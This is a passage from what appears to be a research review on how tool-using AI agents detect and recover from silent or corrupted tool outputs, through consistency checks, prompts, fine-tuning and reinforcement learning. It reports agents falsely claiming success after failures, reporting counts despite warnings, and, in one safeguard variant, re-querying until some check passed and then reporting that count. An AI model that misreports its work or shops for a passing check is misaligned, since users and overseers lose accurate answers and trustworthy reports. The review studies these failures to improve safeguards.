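Consistency also doesn't show that the agent wrote the right query. The team replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers from the public APIs, and in 38 of them the counts added up. In those cases, the agent had written the wrong query for the task, such as one with plain words in place of a named field, and the service had returned consistent results for it.

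Where no exact relation exists, a harness can learn what normal results look like. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives rules from fault-free runs, such as "a price is always positive" or "one field always equals another times a constant". On difficult ToolMaze workflows, these rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. Detection fell to 46% on faults that were modelled on published production incidents and fell outside the kinds of rule the system had learned.

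The rules are nearly useless against a wrong number that looks normal. When Dip and colleagues tried them on filtered counts, the rules gave a warning in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, so a warning was more likely when the count was right.

### What the agent has left after rejecting a return

An agent that has recognised a bad tool output still needs an answer. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of correct, absent and misleading evidence in other settings. The score with no evidence is again roughly what an agent could achieve by rejecting all the misleading evidence.

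| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Verifying factual claims, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| Multi-step questions with a written plan, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8 | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| Multi-step questions with a written plan, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

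Perfect rejection could raise Qwen's score on the factual claims by about 56 points, but Llama's score on the multi-step questions by less than one point. The multi-step score measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are the percentage correct.

Early signs of failure were fairly easy to detect. A simple statistical model used only features of the first tool call, such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. Given one run that failed and one that succeeded, it rated the failing run as riskier about 80% of the time for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that a sceptical prompt brought only modest gains. Repeating the query to verify it often returned the agent to the answer it would have given without evidence. The better that answer is, the more both remedies help. The language models tested are old and small by current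 standards. A newer one would answer more questions correctly from memory, but not questions about recent data such as last quarter's sales.

### Warnings and permission to give no answer

Agents can say when they don't have a good answer, but Dip and colleagues found that they rarely do so unprompted. In their main test, an agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The records are invented and the service returns only a count, so the model can neither know the answer nor read the records. When a fault occurs, it repeats on every call. Without any safeguard, the seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault.

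Telling the agents that the count had failed a consistency check lowered this only to 70.1%. The agents noticed the warning but gave the number anyway. After warnings from an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free tasks, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

After a warning, a short addition to the prompt that let agents answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. When agents had the same permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so they needed both evidence of the fault and an acceptable alternative to a number. The improvement came entirely from agents giving no count, which they did in 76.8% of the runs. Correct counts fell from 14.1% to 5.0%.

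The team had a second language model judge each result, to separate the effect of the evidence the judge saw from the effect of its power to block results. They varied whether the judge could see the results of the consistency queries, and whether its verdict advised the agent or blocked the result. The table shows the share of wrong answers under these conditions.

| | Verdict is advice | Verdict blocks the result |
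|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Letting the judge block a result did not help when it had no evidence, because a wrong count looks the same as a right one to the judge, as it does to the agent. Giving the judge evidence but no power to block helped very little. It flagged the result as suspect in 82.4% of runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged.

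SilentGuard removes a count that fails the exact check and accepts only counts that pass. It left 1.7% of answers wrong and needed no second model. A variant that enforced the same rule but left the failed count visible left 8.8% wrong. Agents in the variant often kept sending queries until another query passed the check, then reported that query's count. This accounted for 130 of the variant's 266 wrong answers. An agent that can choose its own checks may therefore find one that agrees with its answer.

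SilentGuard has a low error rate, but it also gives users fewer answers. In 95.8% of the runs with a fault, the user got no count, and 2.4% of answers were correct, against 16.4% without the safeguard. Some faults happen to leave the right number in place. In tests without a model, the harness cut wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5% on six kinds of fault that the team wrote after finalizing the design. All the remaining errors came from faults that the check could not detect.

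Three newer models reacted quite differently to the same warning.

| Model | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Without help, Sol was the most likely of the three models to give a wrong count as its answer, but it was also by far the most responsive to a warning. So how often a model misses a fault poorly predicts how it will respond to evidence of one. When the team told these models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but the models answered only about a fifth of fault-free tasks correctly.

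A model trained to heed the check still depends on it. After Dip and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse when the check gave a warning, its wrong answers on unfamiliar kinds of fault fell from 73.3% to 6.7%. It still gave a wrong count every time the API returned false but consistent data, because the check then gave no warning.

A warning can also suggest another way to complete a step. Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a note to suspect results that named the broken rule and listed other tools that could do the same step, but agents were free to ignore it. Across four models, completion of 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In later controls, the warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, while a general caution with the list worked as well as a detailed diagnosis. The agents benefited from knowing what to try next, in an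 environment where substitute tools existed. On the catalogue tasks, the best outcome was usually an honest refusal because the agents could not obtain the count.

### What a prompt achieves without training

Yang and colleagues tested how much a single added instruction could reduce agents' adoption of wrong values. They asked agents to compare returns with their own knowledge and the task's requirements (the "compare" prompt), to investigate conflicting returns with further tool calls ("verify"), or to report conflicts and explain the basis of their answers ("disclose"). Six models received each prompt with both correct and corrupted returns. The table shows accuracy when returns were correct (higher is better) and adoption when they were corrupted (lower is better).

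| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

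The agents chose their own searches, so the corrupted value did not reach them on exactly the same questions under each prompt. On the questions where it did, the verify prompt lowered how often agents adopted the corrupted value in search by 4.0 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.5). It lowered adoption by 4.0 points with the sub-agent and 9.8 points with the code tool. When the tools returned correct values, accuracy did not fall for any of the three.

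The compare prompt was more effective against corrupted summaries, with a reduction of 9.8 points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in search and 4.5 with the sub-agent. The model's own knowledge is an independent but often weak source on these tasks, so comparison leads it to doubt good returns as well as bad ones. With the code tool, where the models could solve most of the problems themselves, comparison did not lower accuracy. The disclose prompt had little effect on adoption outside search, which is unsurprising, since an agent can report a conflict and still choose the wrong side.

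The averages combine very different results from individual models. The verify prompt cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong code output by 29.1 points but left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged. For GPT-5.4-mini, the compare prompt cut adoption by 25.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the verify prompt. Muse Glimmer adopted false claims in summaries 11.5 points more often with the disclose prompt than without it.

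The environments also gave agents few useful ways to verify results. Further searches returned the same doctored answer, calling the sub-agent again returned the same stored summary, and rerunning the program produced the same error. An agent could have exposed the faulty code tool by telling it to print 100, a test with a known answer. The modest gains from the verify prompt are therefore better evidence about checks made through a broken tool than about checks in general. Similarly, the plain second run in ToxicBench benefited because the fault had already cleared.

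Yang and colleagues also attached labels to corrupted search results and told the models to take the labels into account. Adoption averaged 70.3% with a "Low" reliability label, 74.9% with "High" and 75.4% with no label. With numerical scores, adoption was 71.5% at 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source lowered adoption by 1.7 to 3.0 points on matched questions, with the largest drop for X.

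These responses are small given how informative the labels should be. If a score of 0.10 means that the tool is right one time in ten, a model that is right half the time should side with the tool in only about 5% of their disagreements. The models may not have read the score as a probability, and a label for a whole result does not show which claim in it is false. The reported effects are for corrupted results, so it is unclear how often a "Low" label would lead a model to reject a correct one.

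The verify prompt is the baseline that any method for training models to check should beat. It adds one instruction and some extra tool calls, and it reduces adoption in search by about four points without a measurable loss of accuracy when the results are correct.

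## Training agents to check by example

The verify prompt includes an instruction to investigate a conflict but doesn't explain how. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the method through example runs in which an agent encounters a fault, diagnoses it and repairs it. Ordinary tool data contains few such runs, so researchers have to create them.

### How to build a set of recoveries

Dataset builders usually start with a correct run of a task and introduce an error into one step. A stronger model or a person then writes the diagnosis and the repair. The builders keep the repaired run only if a program or another model finds that it succeeds.

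In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) made about 5,000 training examples in roughly this way. They broke correct runs in four ways: making a later call too early, repeating a call, leaving out a call that the next one depends on, and corrupting a call's arguments. A language model then simulated the tool and returned a matching error. A model also drafted a "reflection", a short diagnosis of the failure, and two annotators spent 18 days editing these drafts. The original run already contained the correct call, so nobody had to write the repaired one.

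One example concerns a business trip for ten people from New York to Miami.

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Find and book return flights and hotel rooms, and arrange transport between airport and hotel |
| Correct steps | The agent searches for flights and hotels |
| Injected fault | The agent tries to arrange the transport before booking anything |
| Tool's reply | An error: the drop-off point depends on the hotel booking, and the pick-up time on the flight booking |
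| Reflection | The transport has to wait until both bookings exist |
| Repair | The agent books the flights, books the hotel and then arranges the transport |

In supervised fine-tuning on such an example, the model reads the request *l* and the history *H*, which includes the fault, and training raises the probability of the recovery *r*. The loss is

−log π(*r* | *l*, *H*),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the recovery. The history enters only as context, so training does not make the mistake itself more likely.

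### Faults that come with an error message

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a much larger training set, mainly from tool failures. They took tasks from ToolBench, a collection of tasks for public APIs, and cut each run at its first error. GPT-5 received the task, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the error, and wrote the rest of the run after the tag "Recovery:". This produced more than 50,000 runs. About 80% contain a fault, and 20% are clean, included to preserve the model's skill with working tools. An extra term in the loss gives more weight to the words after the tag.

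The faults cover seven classes from an existing catalogue of tool-use errors:

- calling a tool that does not exist
- giving missing or invalid arguments
- making a call that fails
- getting an incomplete result
- getting invalid output
- reasoning wrongly between steps
- handling a recurring error badly

The team also compiled a recovery dictionary of more than 55 specific failures and their remedies, drawn from developer forums, documentation and engineering blogs. After an internal server error, for example, the agent should retry at growing intervals, then stop and report the failure after three or four attempts. If the service denies permission, the agent should report this without retrying. GPT-5 used the dictionary to write the recoveries. When the finished agent meets an error, it looks up the most similar entry in the dictionary and carries out the remedy.

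The table compares this method with no tool training and with training on ToolBench's successful runs. Each cell gives the share of failures the agent recovered from, then the share of tasks it completed.

| Model | No tool training | Successful runs | Recovery runs, no dictionary | Recovery runs and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% / 23.6% | 32.8% / 57.4% | 61.4% / 57.3% | 89.7% / 78.4% |
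| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% / 37.5% | 33.5% / 60.4% | 73.3% / 66.3% | 94.7% / 79.5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% / 52.9% | 51.4% / 56.8% | 81.2% / 70.9% | 96.1% / 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% / 17.5% | 49.2% / 47.3% | 48.6% / 42.7% | 79.8% / 78.7% |

With the dictionary, all four models improved greatly. Llama also claimed success falsely after 19.3% of failures, down from 82.4%. (For Gemma's task success the paper's text gives 87.4%, against 78.4% in its table.)

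Without the dictionary, the benefit of training on recovery runs is much less certain. Gemma completed no more tasks than it did after training on successful runs, and Llama completed fewer, though the other two models gained 6 and 14 points. A large part of the main result therefore comes from the dictionary, a lookup table that the agent consults when it gets an error. The written recoveries still seem to matter, since Vuddanti and colleagues report, without giving figures, that models trained on the faults alone learned little more than to retry once.

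The test also favours the method. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery for each fault. An agent that had learned the dictionary's remedies would score well partly because they matched those guidelines. The paper says that the skill extends to errors absent from the dictionary, but its figures for those errors almost all match the main table exactly, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate test. On unfamiliar APIs, most of the remaining failures involved authentication or pagination (splitting long results into pages). A mishandled page limit also caused the error in the sales query.

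Su and colleagues studied a different fault, the agent's own bad call, but in their examples an error also reveals the fault. They trained mostly by reinforcement learning, with a reward, *S* × *F*, that compares the model's attempt with the reference example. *S* is a weighted average of three scores: how closely the reflection matches the reference in meaning, whether the calls match it exactly (1 or 0), and how closely the final message matches. *F* falls below 1 if a part is missing or superfluous, or if the number of calls is wrong. With *n* calls in the reference and *m* in the attempt, the penalty for a wrong number of calls is proportional to |*n* − *m*| / max(*n*, *m*), which is one third if the model makes three calls and the reference has two. When *S* × *F* is close to zero, the model instead gets some credit for overall similarity to the reference, so that it still has something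 to learn from.

The training helped, but both models started with low scores. Qwen3-4B went from repairing 9.6% of broken calls at the first attempt to 14.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.7% to 4.7%. By comparison, Llama reached 1.5% with a prompt asking for a reflection and 3.2% with supervised fine-tuning on the examples. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 20.8% and Llama's from 5.1% to 7.1%. Su and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from the same training on unbroken runs, so some of the improvement may come from more practice with correct calls.

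They also claim fewer redundant calls, but their main results cover only accuracy, repair rates and training time. The reward does discourage redundant calls, but it would also discourage precautionary checks. If an agent made the right call and added a query to count the matching rows, its calls would no longer match the reference, and it would lose the whole score for that part. That penalty makes sense when the tool's replies are always reliable, as they are in these examples.

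### Mistakes without an error message

An agent's mistake often produces no error message. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The model, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported success at step 43. Across 602 failures in which the mistake eventually became evident, the first clear evidence came a median of 17 steps after the mistake, and in 60% of them it came at the final step.

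The team used the agents' real failures instead of injecting faults. It built long tasks with a known correct value at every step, which let it trace each failure back to the first wrong action that the agent never undid. It then cut the run at that point or up to 25 steps later and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from there with a hint. The first hint identified the step where the agent went wrong. If that wasn't enough, later hints added the conflicting evidence and the affected data, and if those failed too, another model took over. The team kept a continuation only if a program confirmed that it completed the task, then deleted the hints, so the trained model had to find the error without being told that there was one.

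The resulting 8,577 runs averaged 60 steps. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on them. As a control, they trained another copy on successful runs from the same tasks, using the same number of tokens.

| Training | Notices the error in a failed run | Completes an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The middle column is the share of runs in which the agent explicitly recognized that something was wrong after taking over one of the untrained model's failures. The last column is the share of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three attempts from a clean start. Because of the control, this is the best evidence among these studies that agents learn something from recoveries that they don't learn from ordinary good examples.

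The model got better at noticing errors but still rarely repaired them completely. When it took over immediately after the mistake, it completed 4.7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none, the same as before training. Its average score for partial completion rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. The six agents the team tested without this training also gained little from noticing errors, completing the task in 15.6% of runs where they recognized the error and 12.2% of runs where they did not.

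Another weakness of the measure of noticing is that every state in the recovery test and every history in the training set contains an error, so a model that had learned to always report a problem would score well. The team did not count false alarms, though the trained model's improvement on ordinary tasks suggests there were not enough to make it useless.

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *CAST*. They wanted to catch mistaken actions before the agent takes them, because some, such as refunding the wrong purchase, may be impossible to undo. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, five times each. Other models then labelled every action as valid or as one of three kinds of mistake (unsupported information, a broken rule or the wrong tool) and explained the label. These models had access to the correct sequence of actions where it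 was available. The team trained a smaller model, the critic, to give the same labels and explanations without seeing the correct sequence.

In the second stage, an agent attempted the tasks again while the critic reviewed each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision. The team then fine-tuned the agent on the successful runs, including the critiques. The resulting agent can work with or without the critic.

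Training with critiques improved results only slightly more than training on successful runs without them. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B working alone improved from 14.1% to 30.0% after training with critiques, compared with 27.6% after training without them. Its chance of succeeding in all four attempts rose from 5.2% to 14.8%, compared with 12.2% without critiques. On airline tasks, which were not in the training set, its success rate fell from 13.5% to 9.5% when it worked alone but rose to 20.5% with the critic. The smaller Qwen3-4B got worse on airline tasks in both settings, falling from 32.5% to 19.0% alone and to 27.5% with its critic.

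Used as a critic with only a prompt, GPT-4.1 objected to about two thirds of the correct actions it judged. The 8-billion-parameter critic trained on examples objected to about 15% of them and detected faulty actions about as well. These differences affected the agent, Qwen3-32B, which succeeded on average in 31.7% of tasks with no critic, 22.8% with GPT-4.1 and 30.4% with the trained critic. But the trained critic raised the agent's chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts from 11.5% to 19.5%. Many of the actions in the training examples were labelled as valid, so the critic could learn both when to object and when to leave the agent alone.

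### Whether the skill carries over to plausible wrong values

The four studies trained on different faults, with the evidence in different places.

| Study | Fault in the training examples | Where the evidence is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Mostly a tool failure with an error message | The tool's reply | Gemma's recovery rate rose from 23.8% to 89.7% with the dictionary |
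| Su and colleagues | The agent's own bad call, followed by an error message | The tool's reply | Qwen3-4B's first-attempt repairs rose from 9.6% to 14.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own mistake, often long unnoticed | The screen, files and earlier steps | Noticing rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, against 23.6% with successful runs |
| Saeidi and colleagues | The agent's own mistake, before the action takes effect | The conversation, the rules and earlier tool returns | Qwen3-8B's retail success rose from 14.1% to 30.0%, against 27.6% without critiques |

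None of the four studies reports results for plausible wrong values. Vuddanti and colleagues mention silent failures and partial results among the faults they could inject, but don't score them separately. All four teams also fine-tuned fairly small open models, with at most 35 billion parameters. Any claim that this training would stop an agent from reporting $410,000 in the sales query is therefore an inference.

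The inference is weak for error messages, because an agent can learn from them that something has gone wrong and often what to do about it. It can learn neither from the 1,000 well-formed rows with a success code, so an agent that waits for an error before consulting its dictionary would never consult it. Better retrying would also come too late to prevent the silent ingestion that *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes. Kraishan also notes that agents' recovery in ToolMaze fell most when the fault was implicit, which the benchmark's creators attribute to too much trust in the corrupted outputs.

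A little evidence suggests that training on tool failures does not carry over to the agent's own mistakes. Saeidi and colleagues compared PALADIN with their critic on customer-service tasks, where most failures come from the agent's decisions. The success rate was 20.9 percentage points higher with the 8-billion-parameter critic than with PALADIN. However, the critic had been trained on retail tasks from the same benchmark, so the gap may reflect familiarity with the setting as much as the kind of fault.

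Training on the agent's own mistakes could even make it more deferential to tools. In the structured-reflection examples, an error returned by the tool always means that the agent was wrong. Saeidi and colleagues' critic treats an action as a mistake if it conflicts with the agent's observations, which include tool outputs. In the sales query, such a critic would have no basis for flagging $410,000, which agrees with every row the agent has seen. Both kinds of training give the model practice in correcting itself to fit the tool's output, but no one has tested whether either raises adoption rates.

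Hu and colleagues provide the best support for the opposite view. Their model learned to notice problems that no message had reported, sometimes from evidence scattered over many steps, and an agent needs a similar skill to notice that a table ending on 8 August doesn't cover the full quarter requested. But the screens and files in their tests show the true state of the computer, whereas a corrupted return gives the agent false evidence, and there may be nothing else in its history to contradict it. In Tao and Yin's example, the revenue figure is correct but attached to the wrong store, so even careful rereading wouldn't reveal the error. The repairs also differ, because redoing a mistaken step usually helps, while repeating a call to a service with a lasting fault returns the same wrong value.

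Error messages may still be useful if something else can produce them. Dip and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini to respond to a consistency check that reported faults that would otherwise have produced no error message. The model only had to learn what to do when the check reported a fault.

The alternative is to train directly on plausible wrong values, which creates a problem that error messages do not. The person or model writing the recovery can tell which value is false, but the trained model may have no evidence of this. Suppose 80% of the training runs contain a wrong value, wrong and correct values look alike, and the written recovery always rejects the wrong one. Fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its examples, so the model would learn to reject about 80% of such values, whether or not they are correct. If only 1% of values are wrong in use, out of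 10,000 it would reject about 80 wrong values and 7,920 correct ones.

A better set of examples would teach the agent to run a check instead of giving a verdict. In the sales query, the agent would ask for a count whenever it received exactly 1,000 rows. In some examples the count would be 2,400 and the agent would fetch the remaining rows, while in others it would be 1,000 and the agent would report the total without comment. The model could then learn to base its decision on evidence it can see. Such examples are harder to build than a collection of error messages, because each kind of silent fault needs a check that exposes it. Yang and colleagues tried several post-training methods to make models less likely to adopt wrong values, and found only limited gains.

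## Training agents to check by reward

The person writing examples for supervised fine-tuning must know which values are wrong and what a good check looks like. Reinforcement learning needs only a grader that can score the result. If runs with a check score higher than runs without one, the agent can learn to check without seeing an example of checking.

### What a group of attempts can teach

GRPO compares each attempt, or run, with other runs of the same task. If run *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of the run is

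*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − μ) / σ.

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the more training changes the probability.

Suppose an agent attempts the sales query eight times and earns 1 for the correct total and 0 for anything else. In two of the runs, it gets a count from the database before it answers.

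| What the database returns | Runs that succeed | Advantage of the two runs with a check | Advantage of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rows | All eight | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 of 2,400 rows, but a correct count | The two with a check | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 of 2,400 rows and a wrong count | None | 0 | 0 |

When only the two checking runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a success earns 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and a failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. When all eight rewards are equal, no run differs from the mean and the group teaches nothing. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

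On tasks where the tools work, then, checking adds no reward and can even reduce it. If the reward deducts 0.04 for the extra steps of a check, the two checking runs on the clean task score 0.96 and the others score 1. The difference is tiny, but so is the standard deviation it is divided by, so the advantage is −1.73 for the runs with a check and +0.58 for the rest. A small length penalty on a clean task would therefore discourage checking as strongly as a full success on the corrupted task encourages it.

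If the count is also wrong, an agent receives zero reward whether or not it checked. An agent that honestly answers that it cannot determine the total also receives zero, unless the reward function gives credit for honest reports.

Even when a check would succeed, training can reinforce it only if the agent happens to try it. If a share *p* of a group of runs succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so a single success among eight runs gets +2.65. But an agent that checks in 1% of its runs will produce a check in about 8% of groups of eight, compared with 47% of groups of 64.

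An environment that teaches checking therefore needs faults that change the outcome, evidence that exposes them, and a way to reach the right result afterwards, which the agent must sometimes find, alone or with help. The grader has to know the true answer, because a grader that added up the rows the agent received would reward the wrong total of $410,000. The environment also needs correct tool outputs, since an agent trained only on wrong ones could earn full reward by rejecting everything. When an output is correct, the agent must lose some reward for discarding it.

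### Training in a noisy environment

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe NoisyAgent, a method that adds faults to the environment during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on simulated service tasks such as returning a purchase, changing a flight or ordering food. A larger language model played the user and also altered some of the tool returns. It used four kinds of tool noise:

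- failures, where the request returns an error
- incomplete returns, which break off early
- misleading returns, which contain incorrect or inconsistent information
- redundant returns, which add irrelevant detail

The same model also made the simulated users harder to deal with. Their requests could be vague, change midway or include irrelevant information, although the underlying task stayed the same. Misleading returns, the fault most like the one in the sales query, were therefore one of several added difficulties.

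Training begins without noise. Later, the agent attempts each task in a mixture of clean and noisy runs, with at most half of them noisy. The method computes advantages separately for the two sets, because in a single group a clean success would get the same advantage as a noisy one. For example, if four clean runs all succeed and one of four noisy runs does, a single group would give all five successes an advantage of +0.77. With separate groups, the clean runs get zero, the noisy success gets +1.73 and the noisy failures get −0.58.

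The method compares the agent's success rates in clean and noisy runs of the same tasks. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, it makes tool faults more frequent, users more difficult and noisy runs more common.

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared their method with noise-free training using group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), the close relative of GRPO on which they built it. They tested under noise with AgentNoiseBench, which several of them helped to build and which adds similar faults to two existing benchmarks. The table gives Qwen3-32B's average success rate over four attempts per task.

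| Domain | Noisy test: untrained | Trained without noise | Trained with noise | Standard test: untrained | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.1% | 37.7% | 43.2% | 49.1% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Airline | 31.5% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Telecom | 26.5% | 39.3% | 43.4% | 29.0% | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| Delivery | 19.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
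| In-store services | 14.8% | 17.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| Travel | 5.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.8% |

Training with noise raised success by an average of 4.7 points on the noisy test and 1.8 points on the standard test across the six domains. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 3.8 and 1.3 points. So training with noise did not lower success on ordinary tasks, and may have raised it slightly. The gains on the standard test are small and reported without margins of error. The 3-point gain in the airline domain, which has 50 tasks, amounts to six more successes in 200 attempts. However, the gain was positive in every domain for both models.

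Reinforcement learning itself, with or without noise, produced most of the improvement on standard tasks. The paper's appendix lists tasks from the two underlying benchmarks as training data. The comparison with GSPO is still fair because both methods used the same training tasks, but the results don't show how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar services.

The mixture of clean and noisy training runs mattered a great deal. On delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% on the noisy test with the full method and 16.0% with no noise in training. When every training run was noisy, it scored 13.3%, barely above the untrained model's 11.8%, and its score on the standard test fell from 22.3% to 14.8%. Keeping the noise at a constant difficulty instead of raising it lowered the scores much less, to 20.0% on the noisy test and 21.5% on the standard test. Chen, Cai and colleagues attribute the drop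 from all-noisy training to instability. Groups in which every run fails would contribute to this instability, since they provide no training signal.

It is less clear whether the agents learned to check tool outputs. On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls per task after training with noise, compared with 13.9 before training and 13.7 after training without noise. Its messages became twice as long. In one example, a user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the service produced intermittent errors and corrupted fields. The untrained model identified both items, but then started recommending desk lamps and student discounts and never made the return. The trained model made both returns.

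Of 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed under noise, 78% followed the same pattern, in which the untrained model collected all the information it needed and then failed to act. Staying on task despite interruptions is an improvement, but it doesn't require the agent to be any better at telling a wrong value from a right one. The published results don't separate misleading returns from other kinds of noise, so the gain on misleading returns could be large or zero.

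### Finding a signal when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning can stall on hard tasks because all the runs in a group fail, which leaves their advantages at zero. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures as new starting points. The agent first makes eight attempts at a request, and GRPO updates it as usual. The method then takes each faulty call, adds an error message, and has the agent make a new group of attempts from there. With the message as a hint, some of the new attempts are likely to succeed, so the advantages are no longer zero.

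A program writes the error message when the call has the wrong format. For other mistakes, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B receives the agent's call and the correct one, and writes an error like one a real service might return. The message is supposed to help without giving away the answer, and human raters judged that 96 of 100 did. This standard is not very strict, though, since the paper's example of an acceptable message says that a parameter "expects value OPEN".

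On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 28.8% before training, 42.8% after GRPO and 46.8% with the new method. Compared with GRPO, the new method raised the rate of recovery after an error by 5.7 points and the rate of success without any error by 1.75 points. Because the extra attempts took computing time, the team also gave ordinary GRPO the same number of updates. GRPO then reached 41.8% in one comparison and 43.8% in the other, against 46.8% and 46.1% for the new method, so the gain did not come from longer training.

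The wording of the error message also mattered. When every mistake got the same fixed message, Qwen3-8B scored 44.0%, so the second chance alone accounts for less than half of the gain. In a file-handling task, the fully trained model had lost track of a file's location and searched for it before trying again, while the GRPO-trained model invented a parameter that the command doesn't have. The search was a real check, but an error message prompted it. The method compares each call with a reference and tells the agent when the call is faulty. It would give no error message for the truncated sales table, because the call is correct.

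*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes silent faults and controls whether recovery is possible. Its environment can return six kinds of explicit error, or silently return partial data, stale values or factual errors. Any call has a 60% chance of a normal reply. Each training task belongs to one of three scenarios: the original tool works if the agent tries again, the agent has to switch to another tool that reaches the same data, or every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the problem over. If faults instead cleared or persisted at random, an agent could look skilful by retrying blindly, or fail despite making a sensible move.

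The team found that an untrained model usually recovers from tool errors too rarely to provide a useful training signal. They therefore gave the agent a written aid during training, called Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists which tools can replace which, and includes rules for retrying and stopping, along with estimates of how often earlier runs recovered from each kind of error with each tool. With this aid, the agent tries more of the right moves, which training can then reinforce.

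The reward also gives partial credit. A completed task earns up to 1, with deductions for repeated calls and for runs longer than 12 steps. A failed task earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Without partial credit, all runs of the same task earned the same reward in 38% of the training tasks, so the agent learned nothing from those tasks.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. For the last column of the table, the agent had five extra tools that gave it other ways to reach the same data.

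| Set-up | No faults | Faults | Faults, additional tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, memory removed | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training improved success under faults by 6.3 points even after the researchers removed the memory, while success without faults hardly changed. General practice with retail tasks would have raised both, so the gain seems to come from better recovery. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 4.1 points under faults but lost 1.5 without them. The skill carried over weakly to other services, with gains of 2.7 points on an airline benchmark and 1.5 on the function-calling leaderboard.

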